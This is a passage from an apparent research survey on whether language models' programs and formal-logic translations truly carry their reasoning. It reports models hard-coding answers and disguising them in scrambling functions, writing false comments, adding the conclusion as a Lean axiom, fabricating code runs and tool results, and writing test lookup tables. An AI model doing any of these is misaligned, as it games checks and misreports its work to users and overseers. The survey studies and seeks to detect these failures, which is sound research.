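For 792 problems, GPT-5.4 mini also wrote code that was harder to detect. It called a function that multiplied the problem's number by 97, added 13 and scrambled the result in a loop. The function returned a different, plausible-looking number for each problem without using the problem itself. A search for constants would find none. A script like the one in *CodeSteer*, which looks for signs such as loops and numerical operations, would find some here, although the computation has nothing to do with the question. All 792 answers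 were wrong, so checking accuracy was enough to catch these programs. It would not have caught a program that returned a remembered or previously worked-out answer that happened to be right.

Another 18 programs had comments that falsely described a value as computed by the code. Adikari and Herath point out that such a comment could get past a human reviewer more easily than a bare constant.

The conditions encouraged shortcuts. The models worked through the problems in bulk, could not test or improve their code, and ran only once in each condition. GPT-5.4 mini failed to attempt a computation for 87.0% of problems when it had to put the solutions to a hundred problems in one file, but for 41.8% when each solution had its own file. The overall rate of 38.4% is therefore weak evidence of how a stronger model would behave when answering one question at a time.

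*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* reports a much lower rate for three open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The models wrote programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and a task about rearranging blocks, and were instructed to let the program find the solution. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 (2.6%) had a hard-coded answer. One model wrote 40 of those 47, all on the same task. The tasks and prompts differ too much from those of Stein and colleagues for a comparison to show whether models have improved.

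This audit also looked for less obvious ways in which a program can carry over an answer from the prose. A language model compared each program with the reasoning before it, and a person who checked 40 of its verdicts agreed with 38. It found two further kinds of program:

- In 88 partly fixed programs, the code did some computation, but the model had already made some of the decisions. In one case, the model had decided that the user should go straight to Pacific Heights and meet Barbara for an hour. The program calculated the arrival and finishing times but considered no other plan.
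- In 28 steered programs, the code searched for a solution, but the model had arranged the search to return the answer it already had. One program tried every possible departure and meeting time, with a rule for breaking ties that the model had chosen to reproduce its own itinerary.

These programs show that a model can write a computation around an answer it has already chosen. They made up 6.5% of the programs that ran. The true share could be higher, because this method detects only answers that appear in the model's written reasoning.

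When the answer in the prose was right, accuracy again differed little between the groups, with hard-coded, partly fixed, steered and independent programs all correct at least 93% of the time. When the prose was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs gave a correct answer, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. However, 37 of those 84 returned the same wrong answer as the prose, so a program can repeat an error without visibly copying it.

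Warning the models not to solve the problem in advance worked better against hard-coded constants than against subtler cases. On one scheduling task, GPT-OSS-120B had written 40 hard-coded programs. One warning reduced this to zero, and another reduced it to one. The number of partly hard-coded programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second. At least with the first warning, some of the hard-coding may have moved into a less visible form.

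Hiding the values from the model was more reliable. The researchers replaced names, times and durations in the scheduling problems with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T3`, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The model then lacked the information to work out the answer and write it into the program. Accuracy did not fall, and it rose from 66% to 82% on the task where GPT-OSS-120B had hard-coded so many answers.

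In the clips question, this would mean replacing 48 with a name such as `N`. The model could no longer write 72 or 24 as a constant, though it could still multiply `N` by 1.5 without showing the halving. Unlike a check on form, the method prevents hard-coding, so no one needs to spot it in the code. But it works only when a question's values can be separated from its structure, and the researchers tried it on just two scheduling tasks with two models. It would not help with the question about Karachi, where the model has to supply the facts itself.

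## Experiments on translation into formal logic

Logic problems are easier to check than the question about Karachi because they are meant to state all their premises. Each line of a formalization should match something in the text, so anything extra is easy to spot.

Several of the experiments use Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The premises become axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and the conclusion becomes a theorem to be proved. Lean's kernel, a small core program, uses fixed rules to check that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it never receives the original text.

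Suppose a problem says that every nurse on a ward is vaccinated and that Omar is vaccinated, then asks whether Omar is a nurse. The premises don't settle this, since Omar could be a vaccinated patient. But Lean accepts the following proof (without the lines that introduce the names):

```lean
axiom extra : Nurse omar
theorem goal : Nurse omar := extra
```

The first line assumes the conclusion and the second proves it from that assumption. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the premises support the conclusion, just as a program that only sets `answer = 72` doesn't show whether 72 follows from the problem.

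Researchers in this field call a translation faithful when it means the same as the text. "Accurate" is clearer, because faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns the process behind the answer. Accuracy is still relevant to faithfulness, because an error that happens to make a proof possible raises the suspicion that the model chose its axioms to suit the answer.

### Four kinds of error

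*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looks for such errors. It divides formalization mistakes into four categories, which the table illustrates with the problem about Omar.

| Category | Example | Can Lean now prove that Omar is a nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Every nurse is vaccinated" becomes "everyone vaccinated is a nurse" | Yes |
| Fabrication | A new axiom states that Omar is a nurse | Yes |
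| Omission | "Every nurse is vaccinated" becomes "everyone is vaccinated" | No |
| Contradiction | The axioms state that Omar is vaccinated and that he isn't | Yes, because a contradiction proves anything |

Mistranslation covers eight faults, such as using "and" for "if", "some" for "all", or the wrong predicate or person. Earlier researchers had catalogued these faults in single-sentence translations by logic students and language models. A model that formalizes a whole problem can also invent premises or omit them, so Kim and colleagues added the other three categories.

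They use the term "formalization gaming" only for errors that allow a proof that an accurate translation would not. The omission in the table would not count. The definition depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't require intent by the model.

### Proofs written in a single pass

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. Of these, 203 came from FOLIO, a collection of short English stories with conclusions that are true, false or uncertain, and 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multistep questions with yes-or-no answers. In the main experiment, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could try again, for up to three attempts in total. The researchers ran each condition three times.

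In the free condition, the model decided whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain. In the directed condition, it received each problem twice, once with an instruction to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false, and it could report failure instead. The nudged condition added a hint that "a straightforward literal translation" might not be enough. It also removed the example of a reported failure from the prompt, so its results reflect both changes.

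Having the model try to prove each problem's statement in one run and its negation in another gives a check that needs no judge. Consistent axioms cannot prove both, so if the model succeeds both times, it must have translated the problem differently in the two runs, unless the premises contradict each other.

The results were mostly reassuring. Between 87% and 99% of outputs compiled in Lean, so difficulty with the language did not hold the models back. They usually reported failure when told to prove a conclusion that was not true. Only 72 of the 203 FOLIO conclusions are true, so a perfect prover told to prove them all would fail 64.5% of the time. GPT-5 failed 65.7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 64.4%. With the nudge, both rates fell only to about 62%. In the free condition, 94% to 98% of the models' definite answers were correct.

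Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, then examined 124 proofs that had led to wrong answers and classified the translations in 95 of them as accurate. A valid proof from an accurate translation should give the right answer, so each of these 95 cases suggests a faulty question or label, a reported answer that didn't match the theorem, or an error that the judge missed.

Faulty questions probably explain many of these cases. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited the part of FOLIO that these problems came from and found 17 wrong labels, about 8.4% of the total. Of the 275 entries whose formulas they checked, 42.5% had an incorrect expert formalization and 17.8% had an ambiguous sentence. After they corrected the formulas and vocabulary, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on the same translation task.

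Flaws in the data also explain many of the cases in which a model proved both a conclusion and its negation. FOLIO had 7 to 11 such cases, depending on the model and condition. The premises of one story include both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, so any conclusion follows from an accurate translation. After Kim and colleagues excluded flawed problems like this one, no model had more than four cases left in any condition. Multi-LogiEval had between 3 and 11 cases, some of them due to ambiguous wording. One of its questions is "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The answer is yes if this means that sunburn would imply sunny weather, but no if it also claims that Alex got sunburnt.

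The nudge had some effect. The judge found inaccurate translations in 17 of the 49 wrong proofs from the nudged condition, compared with 12 of the 75 from the other two conditions. But the model had added the conclusion as an axiom in only two of these 29 cases. The most common fault, found in 11 cases, was an axiom that stated common knowledge missing from the text.

### Separating translation from proof

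One safeguard is to fix the translation before the model tries to prove anything. Kim and colleagues tested this in two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. In the second, it received this formalization and the original text, and had to replace the placeholder with a proof without changing anything else. Only the instruction prevented changes, so the researchers compared the formalizations from the two stages afterwards.

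GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. The researchers analysed 105 of these and found that 59 added the conclusion itself, as in the proof about Omar. Another 17 added common knowledge, 13 added something with no apparent basis, and 12 created a contradiction.

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly after failing to find a proof without them. On the 73 problems where it added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts in the second stage, compared with 1.31 for the other runs. Logic-LM avoids the pressure to add axioms after a failed proof because a solver looks for the proof, and "unknown" is an acceptable result.

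DeepSeek-R1 changed its axioms in the second stage only twice. Its wrong answers came from mistranslating premises in the first stage. Comparing the two stages cannot reveal these errors because both versions contain them.

Splitting the task also made the answers worse. In the free condition, GPT-5 gave a definite answer to an uncertain FOLIO conclusion 13 times in 207 attempts. With two stages it did so 90 times, and DeepSeek-R1's count rose from 12 to 55. Added axioms can't account for all of GPT-5's errors, since it added them only 73 times across all of FOLIO. The first-stage translations also varied between runs. A premise beginning "Someone either advertises cleverly" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

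### The medals and the design by Max

The two models handled a gap in one FOLIO problem differently. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. People connect the two easily because those games took place in Tokyo. A formal proof needs an explicit rule, missing from the text, that whoever wins the most medals in the place where an event is held wins the most medals at that event.

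| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise as formalized | The US won the most medals in a place, Tokyo | The US won the most medals at an event, the last Olympics |
| Conclusion as formalized | The US won the most medals at an event, the last Olympics | The same statement as the premise |
| Proof | Adds the conclusion as an axiom | Repeats the premise |
| Reported answer | Uncertain | True (correct) |

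GPT-5 translated the premise accurately but could not prove the conclusion from it. In the second stage it added the whole conclusion as an axiom, when only the linking rule was missing. It then answered "uncertain" even though its proof had compiled, apparently because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate. The answer therefore did not come from the proof. A system that took its answer from Lean, as the formal guarantee requires, would have returned "true", which is correct, but from a proof that assumed its own conclusion.

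DeepSeek-R1 removed the difficulty during translation. Its written reasoning covers both interpretations and includes the remark that the one about the event "would make the theorem trivial", which is the one it chose. The choice is defensible, since the sentence about Tokyo almost certainly refers to the Olympics. But the formal version omits the step from the city to the games, which is the only reasoning the problem requires. Someone who read only the Lean code would think the text had stated the conclusion outright. The judge did not flag the translation, and an accuracy test would favour DeepSeek-R1 over GPT-5.

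In the other case, from the free condition, the mismatch between the written reasoning and the formal output is more obvious. The conclusion mentions "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 took the phrase to mean designs that Max adores, and it formalized this with the predicate `Adores`. It then concluded in its reasoning that the answer was uncertain, but reported "true", when the correct answer was "false". The judge missed the change of meaning here too. The code does not show that the model had just reached a different verdict in prose.

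People found these two cases by reading the outputs closely, and nobody knows how many similar ones remain. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed and some false alarms. For the FOLIO problems, they compared the verdicts with the dataset's own formalizations, many of which the audit by Brunello and colleagues found to be wrong. The experiment covered only two models, both now superseded, and tested no pressure stronger than the nudge. Its conclusions about gaming are based on 29 inaccurate translations and a handful of problems proved in both directions. It is fair to conclude that these models rarely forced a proof in a single pass, but the experiment cannot give a reliable rate for subtler mistranslation.

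### Unstated assumptions in contracts

Gaps like the one in the medals problem are common in ordinary text. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logic. The Z3 solver then determined whether a given statement followed from a clause, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers first rechecked 400 existing labels by the standards of strict logic and changed 89 of them to "neither". For example, one clause covers information disclosed in any form. A lawyer would take that to include spoken information, but a solver can't derive this without an axiom that speech is a form of disclosure.

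This makes it harder to say what counts as a fabricated axiom. The 17 axioms of common knowledge that GPT-5 added are errors in a logic test, but some might be reasonable in a contract. The two people who labelled the clauses disagreed in 19% of cases, mostly over whether a statement followed or needed a further assumption.

Wang and colleagues also had each model classify its own formulas without relying on Z3's verdict. All five models scored higher this way than the solver did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0%, compared with 74.5% for Z3 on the same formulas, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.2%, compared with 45.3%. The models probably filled gaps in the formulas with unwritten assumptions. In all five, the researchers found verdicts that were presented as the result of formal reasoning but disagreed with the solver. The formulas in those cases make the verdict look justified but do not support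 it.

### Methods for checking translations

A solver can compare two formulas, but not a formula with an English sentence. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) calls checking a formula against a sentence "an open challenge". Most methods instead compare the formula with a substitute for the sentence, so they miss any error that the substitute shares. They also test only whether the translation matches the text, not how the model arrived at it.

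In the two-stage experiment, the substitute was the model's earlier version, which already contained DeepSeek-R1's mistakes. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a related method that formalizes the same requirement several times and uses a solver to compare the results. Disagreement suggests that the requirement is ambiguous, but agreement is weaker evidence because a model may make the same mistake every time.

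#### Back-translation

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model formalize a rule, translate the formula back into English, and formalize that English again without seeing the original. Z3 then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repair, the formulas were equivalent for between 45% and 67% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. A repair procedure, in which the model identified and redid the faulty step, raised this to between 79% and 86%.

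Passing is useful but imperfect evidence that a formalization is correct. One of the researchers judged 25 of the formalizations without knowing the solver's verdicts, and found a minor flaw in one of the 14 that had passed and in three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight failures were false alarms, which can happen when the translation back into English changes the meaning. An automatic comparison of the original and back-translated English flagged about 16% of the rules that passed, but it relied on a small language model that is unreliable on legal text.

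The method cannot detect an error that both translations preserve. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the English version will leave it out too, and the second formula will match the first. DeepSeek-R1's formula for the medals premise would probably pass for this reason. Its English version would say that the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics, and translating that sentence back into logic would produce the same formula.

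#### Equivalence with a trusted formula

Where experts have written a correct formalization, a prover can test whether it and the model's version imply each other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) shows that this test is too easy to pass in mathematics. For example, Lean's library can be used to prove both that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. Each statement therefore implies the other, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. Under two of four prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol proved that each statement implied the other for 43 and 45 of 104 pairs that differed in meaning.

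Their remedy is to inspect the finished proof. It may use only a few kinds of step, such as rearranging a statement or rewriting part of it with an equation from the library, and it must depend on the other statement. With the best prompt, this audit rejected all 104 pairs and accepted 330 of 407 equivalent ones. It wrongly rejected the other 77, so a rejection does not prove a difference in meaning. *ITPEval* (2026) gives the same warning about BEq, an earlier test of this type.

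The audit also needs a correct reference, and the errors in FOLIO show that even experts' formulas may be wrong. For problems like those in the two-stage experiment, there may be no usable reference, because the model invents its own vocabulary. The survey by Brunello and colleagues gives the example "Every student passed some exam". A formula can treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, or give each student the single property of having passed some exam. Both are reasonable, but a solver would not find them equivalent unless it is also given a formula relating the two vocabularies.

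*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tests formalizations without comparing them to a reference. A language model reads the original sentence and proposes statements that should follow from it or imply it, and Lean checks whether the same holds for the formalization. If the formalization of a theorem about primes greater than 2 omits "greater than 2", for instance, it will have consequences for the number 2 that the original lacks. The method caught 89.6% of altered statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of good ones. A model acting as judge caught 63.3%, and checking only that Lean accepted the statement caught 41.2%.

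Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that their method misses differences of convention that don't affect what Lean can prove. Li and colleagues' objection also seems to apply. If a prover can establish two unrelated theorems from the library, it can derive the same consequences from both. The method therefore relies partly on the prover's limits, and may work less well as provers improve.

#### Model judges and grammar

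Asking a language model whether a formula matches its sentence is the simplest check, but results vary greatly. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested small models on 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error. The best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. Back-translation had the opposite fault, accepting just 0.9% of the correct formulas. Larger models do better. In the FOLIO audit, Gemma 4 31B wrongly flagged only about 3% of accurate formalizations. By reviewing the entries it flagged, people could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy after checking about a fifth of it.

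FOL-Proof reaches its verdict without a language model. It uses a large hand-written grammar of English to find the possible readings of each sentence and fixed rules to turn them into formulas. Z3 then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the search is incomplete or the grammar can't handle the sentence, the system gives no verdict. The formula's predicates must match words in the sentence, so the system could not certify `Adores` as a translation of "a design by Max".

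On the 2,000 long sentences, FOL-Proof made no mistakes. Clark and Katz then used it to screen translations for three standard sets of logic questions, which are written in simple, regular English. The solver answered a question only if every premise and the question itself had passed. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in the three sets. The rules also need adjusting for each new set, because datasets formalize the same phrases differently.

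Ambiguity caused most of the remaining errors. The grammar allows a sentence such as "Some nurse is not vaccinated" to mean that no nurse is vaccinated, so FOL-Proof certified formulas with that meaning, although English speakers would rarely intend it.

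## Evidence about reasoning outside the program

FOL-Proof checks a formula against its sentence, but this check doesn't cover what the model did before it wrote the formula or what it does with the solver's result. In PAL, the model does nothing with the result, because the program's output is the answer. But most current systems let the model reason in prose first, decide when to run code, and write the answer itself.

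### Code interpreters

With a code interpreter, a model alternates between prose and code. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, set out the procedure formally. The model reads the question and writes some reasoning and a piece of code. The interpreter runs the code and returns the output. The model then reads everything so far, including the question, and continues in the same way until it writes a final answer. If Q is the question, R the prose, C the code and O the outputs, the probability of an answer A is:

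P(A | Q, R, C, O)

The interpreter still guarantees that O = E(C), so the outputs follow from the code, but it doesn't guarantee that A follows from O. Python could print 72 for the clips question and the model could still answer 96, because its input still includes a professor's opinion in the question. Training doesn't necessarily make the answer follow from the outputs. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues train the model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, whether or not the answer agrees with any output.

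The answer may not come from the code. *CoRT* (2025), which trains reasoning models to use an interpreter, reports that the models tend to work through complex calculations in prose first and then run code to verify the result. A program that confirms an answer is good evidence that the answer is right, but it explains only how the answer was checked. The prose before it has all the problems of an ordinary chain-of-thought.

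#### Correct answers with weaker arguments

Access to an interpreter can also change the argument a model writes. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition mathematics problems that a language model had classified as ones where Python helps but cannot supply the whole solution. They kept 1,000 of these for testing. On such a problem, a model might search numerically for the smallest value of an expression and report the result without proving that no smaller value exists. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "tool-induced myopia".

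Seven models attempted the problems with and without an interpreter. In the table, "missing steps" is the percentage of a reference solution's steps that the model's solution lacks. A judge also compared each model's two solutions to the same problem, and the last column shows how often it preferred the one written with code because it had fewer errors. Both measures cover only problems with correct final answers.

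| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Missing steps without code | Missing steps with code | Solution with code preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
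| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |

Average accuracy rose by 5.5 points, but o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for more than four-fifths of the gain. The judge preferred the solutions models wrote when they had code for only these two, and the preference was very slight for o4-mini. The other five models gained an average of 1.3 points in accuracy, and the judge rated their arguments worse than the ones they wrote without code.

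Missing steps increased for all seven models, though only by 2.6 points on average. This measure can penalize a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference, and solutions that use code may well take different routes more often. The judge was GPT-5, itself one of the seven models, and its preferences sometimes conflict with the other measures. For example, it preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with code, but a separate model trained to check individual steps scored them 57.8 on average, compared with 77.9 for those without code.

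For most models, the more often a solution called the interpreter, the worse it compared with the same model's solutions without code. The number of calls may not be the cause, since harder problems may require both more computation and a longer argument. With code, arithmetic mistakes became less common, but unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions generally became more common.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions themselves and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. They had chosen the ten most suspicious solutions from each model according to their automatic measures, so this figure does not estimate how common the failure is. Solutions from weaker models often contained phrases that revealed the shortcut, such as "one numerically finds". GPT-5 tended to replace derivations with code results without comment.

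These measures concern whether the written argument justifies the answer, not whether it describes how the model found the answer. For example, "A numerical search gives 12, so the minimum is 12" is a poor proof, but it may be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

Improving the justification could make the account less faithful. To get better justifications, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues first told GPT-4.1 to treat code results as hints and "derive the solution through mathematical reasoning". The judge preferred the new solutions to the original ones with code 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. They then trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same results to favour fuller derivations over ones that relied on code output. This raised the preference to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%. But a model could satisfy the instruction and the training by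 finding an answer through search and then writing a derivation that played no part in finding it.

#### Reports of code that never ran

A model that writes its own answer can also claim to have run code when it hasn't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a user asked a chatbot for the result of some code. The chatbot replied "Here's the result of running the above code" and gave made-up output. In another conversation, a user asked whether the model had called a function to make it run, and the model replied that it could not run code.

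*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for such claims in models' answers to 436 problems in atmospheric science. The study confirmed ten fabricated runs, eight by two models adapted for climate science and two by Qwen-3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. It found none by frontier models. The search relied on telltale wording in the replies, so it could have missed others.

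Ran and colleagues did find a milder mismatch in a frontier model. One problem about how emissions spread through the air required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5's program used a different set, Briggs's, but the model's description of the code named Turner's. The program's output was the answer in this test, so the code still determined the result, and a reader could discover the substitution by checking the coefficients in the program.

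*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found much more fabrication. It gave thirteen agents simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather and booking appointments. The share of runs in which an agent reported a tool's result without successfully calling any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In a pilot with real tools, including a Python interpreter, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 11.6% of runs, close to their 13.8% with simulated tools.

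The software around the models caused much of the problem. It allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, then accepted the answer without making the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no successful call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. Gurram's rates therefore may not apply to the same models with other software.

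These models are old by current standards, but newer ones can also fabricate results. According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6. This is only a related case, because a fabricated research result does not necessarily involve a fabricated code run.

A log of what the interpreter ran is enough to detect a fabricated run. Fabricated runs cannot occur in PAL, because there is no answer until the program has run.

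### Thinking before the program

Reasoning models usually write a passage of thinking before they write code. Even if the program's output is the answer, this thinking may have decided what the program would do. If T is the thinking, the probability of a program is:

P(C | Q) = Σ_T P(T | Q) · P(C | T, Q)

The last factor contains Q, so something in the question can affect the program without appearing in the thinking. Ordinary chain-of-thought has the same weakness, because something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the chain.

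Jia and colleagues observed this gap in their code-repair experiment, where a small model learned to pass tests by writing lookup tables. In one example, the program was supposed to check whether a small grid of symbols appears inside a larger one. The prompt contained a faulty program, eight tests, and a comment telling the model not to store the test inputs in a lookup table.

After standard training, the model wrote in its thinking about inputs that the code might not handle and proposed comparing the small grid with successive parts of the larger one. The program it then wrote instead checked whether the input matched one of the eight tests and, if so, returned the stored answer.

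#### Training changes that made the shortcut visible

In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, the tests score them, and an update to the network makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A lookup table scores as well as a real repair, and the model gains nothing by mentioning the table in its thinking. Jia and colleagues kept the scoring the same but tried four changes to the update:

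- The update mask prevents the program's tokens from drawing directly on the prompt while the update is being calculated. Information from the prompt can reach them only through the thinking.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation unchanged but stops the update from reinforcing the direct connections between the prompt and the program.
- CoT Gradient allows only the token positions in the thinking to contribute directly to changes in the network's weights.
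- FACT slightly distorts the network's internal representation of the prompt, in a direction chosen to make the update's objective worse. This is meant to discourage the model from relying on shortcuts in the prompt.

The models still wrote lookup tables after each of the four changes, but with the update mask, CoT Gradient and FACT, the tables appeared in the thinking far more often. The gradient mask had little effect. CoT Gradient gave the most consistent results, and nearly all of its lookup-table solutions came with thinking that revealed the strategy, as judged by a language model. The pattern was the same for the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

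The improvement is narrow. In the grid example, two of the three models that revealed the table still began their thinking with vague remarks about unhandled inputs, and the third began by describing errors in how the code read and searched the grids. All three then introduced "a corrected version", which was the lookup table. Their thinking shows what they were about to write, but not why they chose a table instead of repairing the code.

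The table was also visible in the program. Anyone who read the code of this kind of trivial program could have found the shortcut, even after standard training, but someone who relied on the thinking would have missed it.

A hint can be harder to detect because it may influence the code without leaving an obvious trace. Jia and colleagues tested such hints only on questions that models answered in prose. In one experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. With standard training, the model learned to follow the guess but rarely mentioned it. All four changes made it mention the guess more often.

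In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics without hints and given wrong hints only during testing. Models trained with CoT Gradient followed these hints about as often as models trained in the standard way. But when they did, their thinking acknowledged the hint at least implicitly in about 90% of cases. With standard training, that rate fell as training went on. CoT Gradient therefore made the influence of unfamiliar hints easier to see but did not reduce it. The update and gradient masks were too computationally demanding to test at this scale.

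### What hidden states can show

Written thinking can omit an influence, so some researchers look for evidence inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact from these numbers. For a yes-or-no fact, it calculates:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers choose *w* and *b* using examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. Accurate predictions show that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read, but not that the model uses it.

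#### Predicting whether code will work

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether code written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would pass its tests. The probe used the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Across 444 programming tasks, the probe scored an AUC of 0.881. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

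Some of the probe's performance could have come from prompt length, which alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of the hidden state that varied in proportion to length, the probe still scored 0.842.

The result doesn't show that the model had already settled on a program or an answer. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the model solved only 40.1% of them on the first attempt. Di Cicco controlled for prompt length but not for difficulty, so the probe may largely have learned to recognize hard tasks, which would let it predict failures without any information about what the model would write.

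#### Reading an answer before the model can use it

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, looked for the answer itself. They gave 16 models short Python programs and asked for each program's output, which was always a single digit. The models did not write the programs and could not run them, so they had to work out each result internally.

The researchers applied two tests at every layer. One used a probe to read the answer from the hidden state. The other copied the hidden state into a separate run of the same model, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If they produced the right digit, the copied state contained the answer in a form that the model could use without further access to the code.

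The probe usually succeeded first. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before the first layer at which both tests succeeded, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

A model can therefore work out the result of a small program without an interpreter. It might do the same for a program it is about to write, although this experiment did not test that. The gap between the two tests also suggests that even if a probe found 72 in a model's hidden state before it wrote the first line of the clips program, the number might not yet be in a form that could influence the code.

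Some information that can be read from a model's hidden states does not help the model answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a task that involved tracking nested brackets. A probe read the nesting depth from the hidden states with 82% accuracy, but the model got every final answer wrong.

#### Mistaking the next words for a decision

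A probe may also detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several possible answers. They looked at the point just before a model's reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate, in cases where the correct answer had not yet appeared. They trained one probe to identify the candidate about to appear and another to identify the model's final answer.

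For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer became readable just before the model stated it. A probe identified it 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before it appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before.

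A high score from an answer probe may therefore mean only that the answer is the next thing the model will write. But this doesn't explain every high score. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. They had changed the model, the task and the probe design together, so they could not tell which change reversed the result.

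Programs could help separate these explanations. The halving program for the clips question doesn't contain 72, and in PAL the model stops writing before Python computes it. If a probe could read 72 from the hidden states while the model wrote this program, it would not be because the model was about to write 72. The test would have to exclude programs that contain the answer as a constant or in a comment.

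### Experiments that could test programs directly

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a hint changes the program a model writes as its reasoning, or whether the model has fixed its answer before writing the first line. The lookup tables come closest to showing a shortcut in the prompt changing a program, but they arose through training on visible tests. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* found steered programs, which are also relevant, but its audit could detect only answers stated in the thinking. Researchers could test both questions with existing methods.

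#### Testing whether a hint changes the program

The basic experiment would have a model write many programs for the same question, half of them with a hint and half without. The solver would run them all. If *h* is the wrong answer suggested by the hint, the effect of the hint is:

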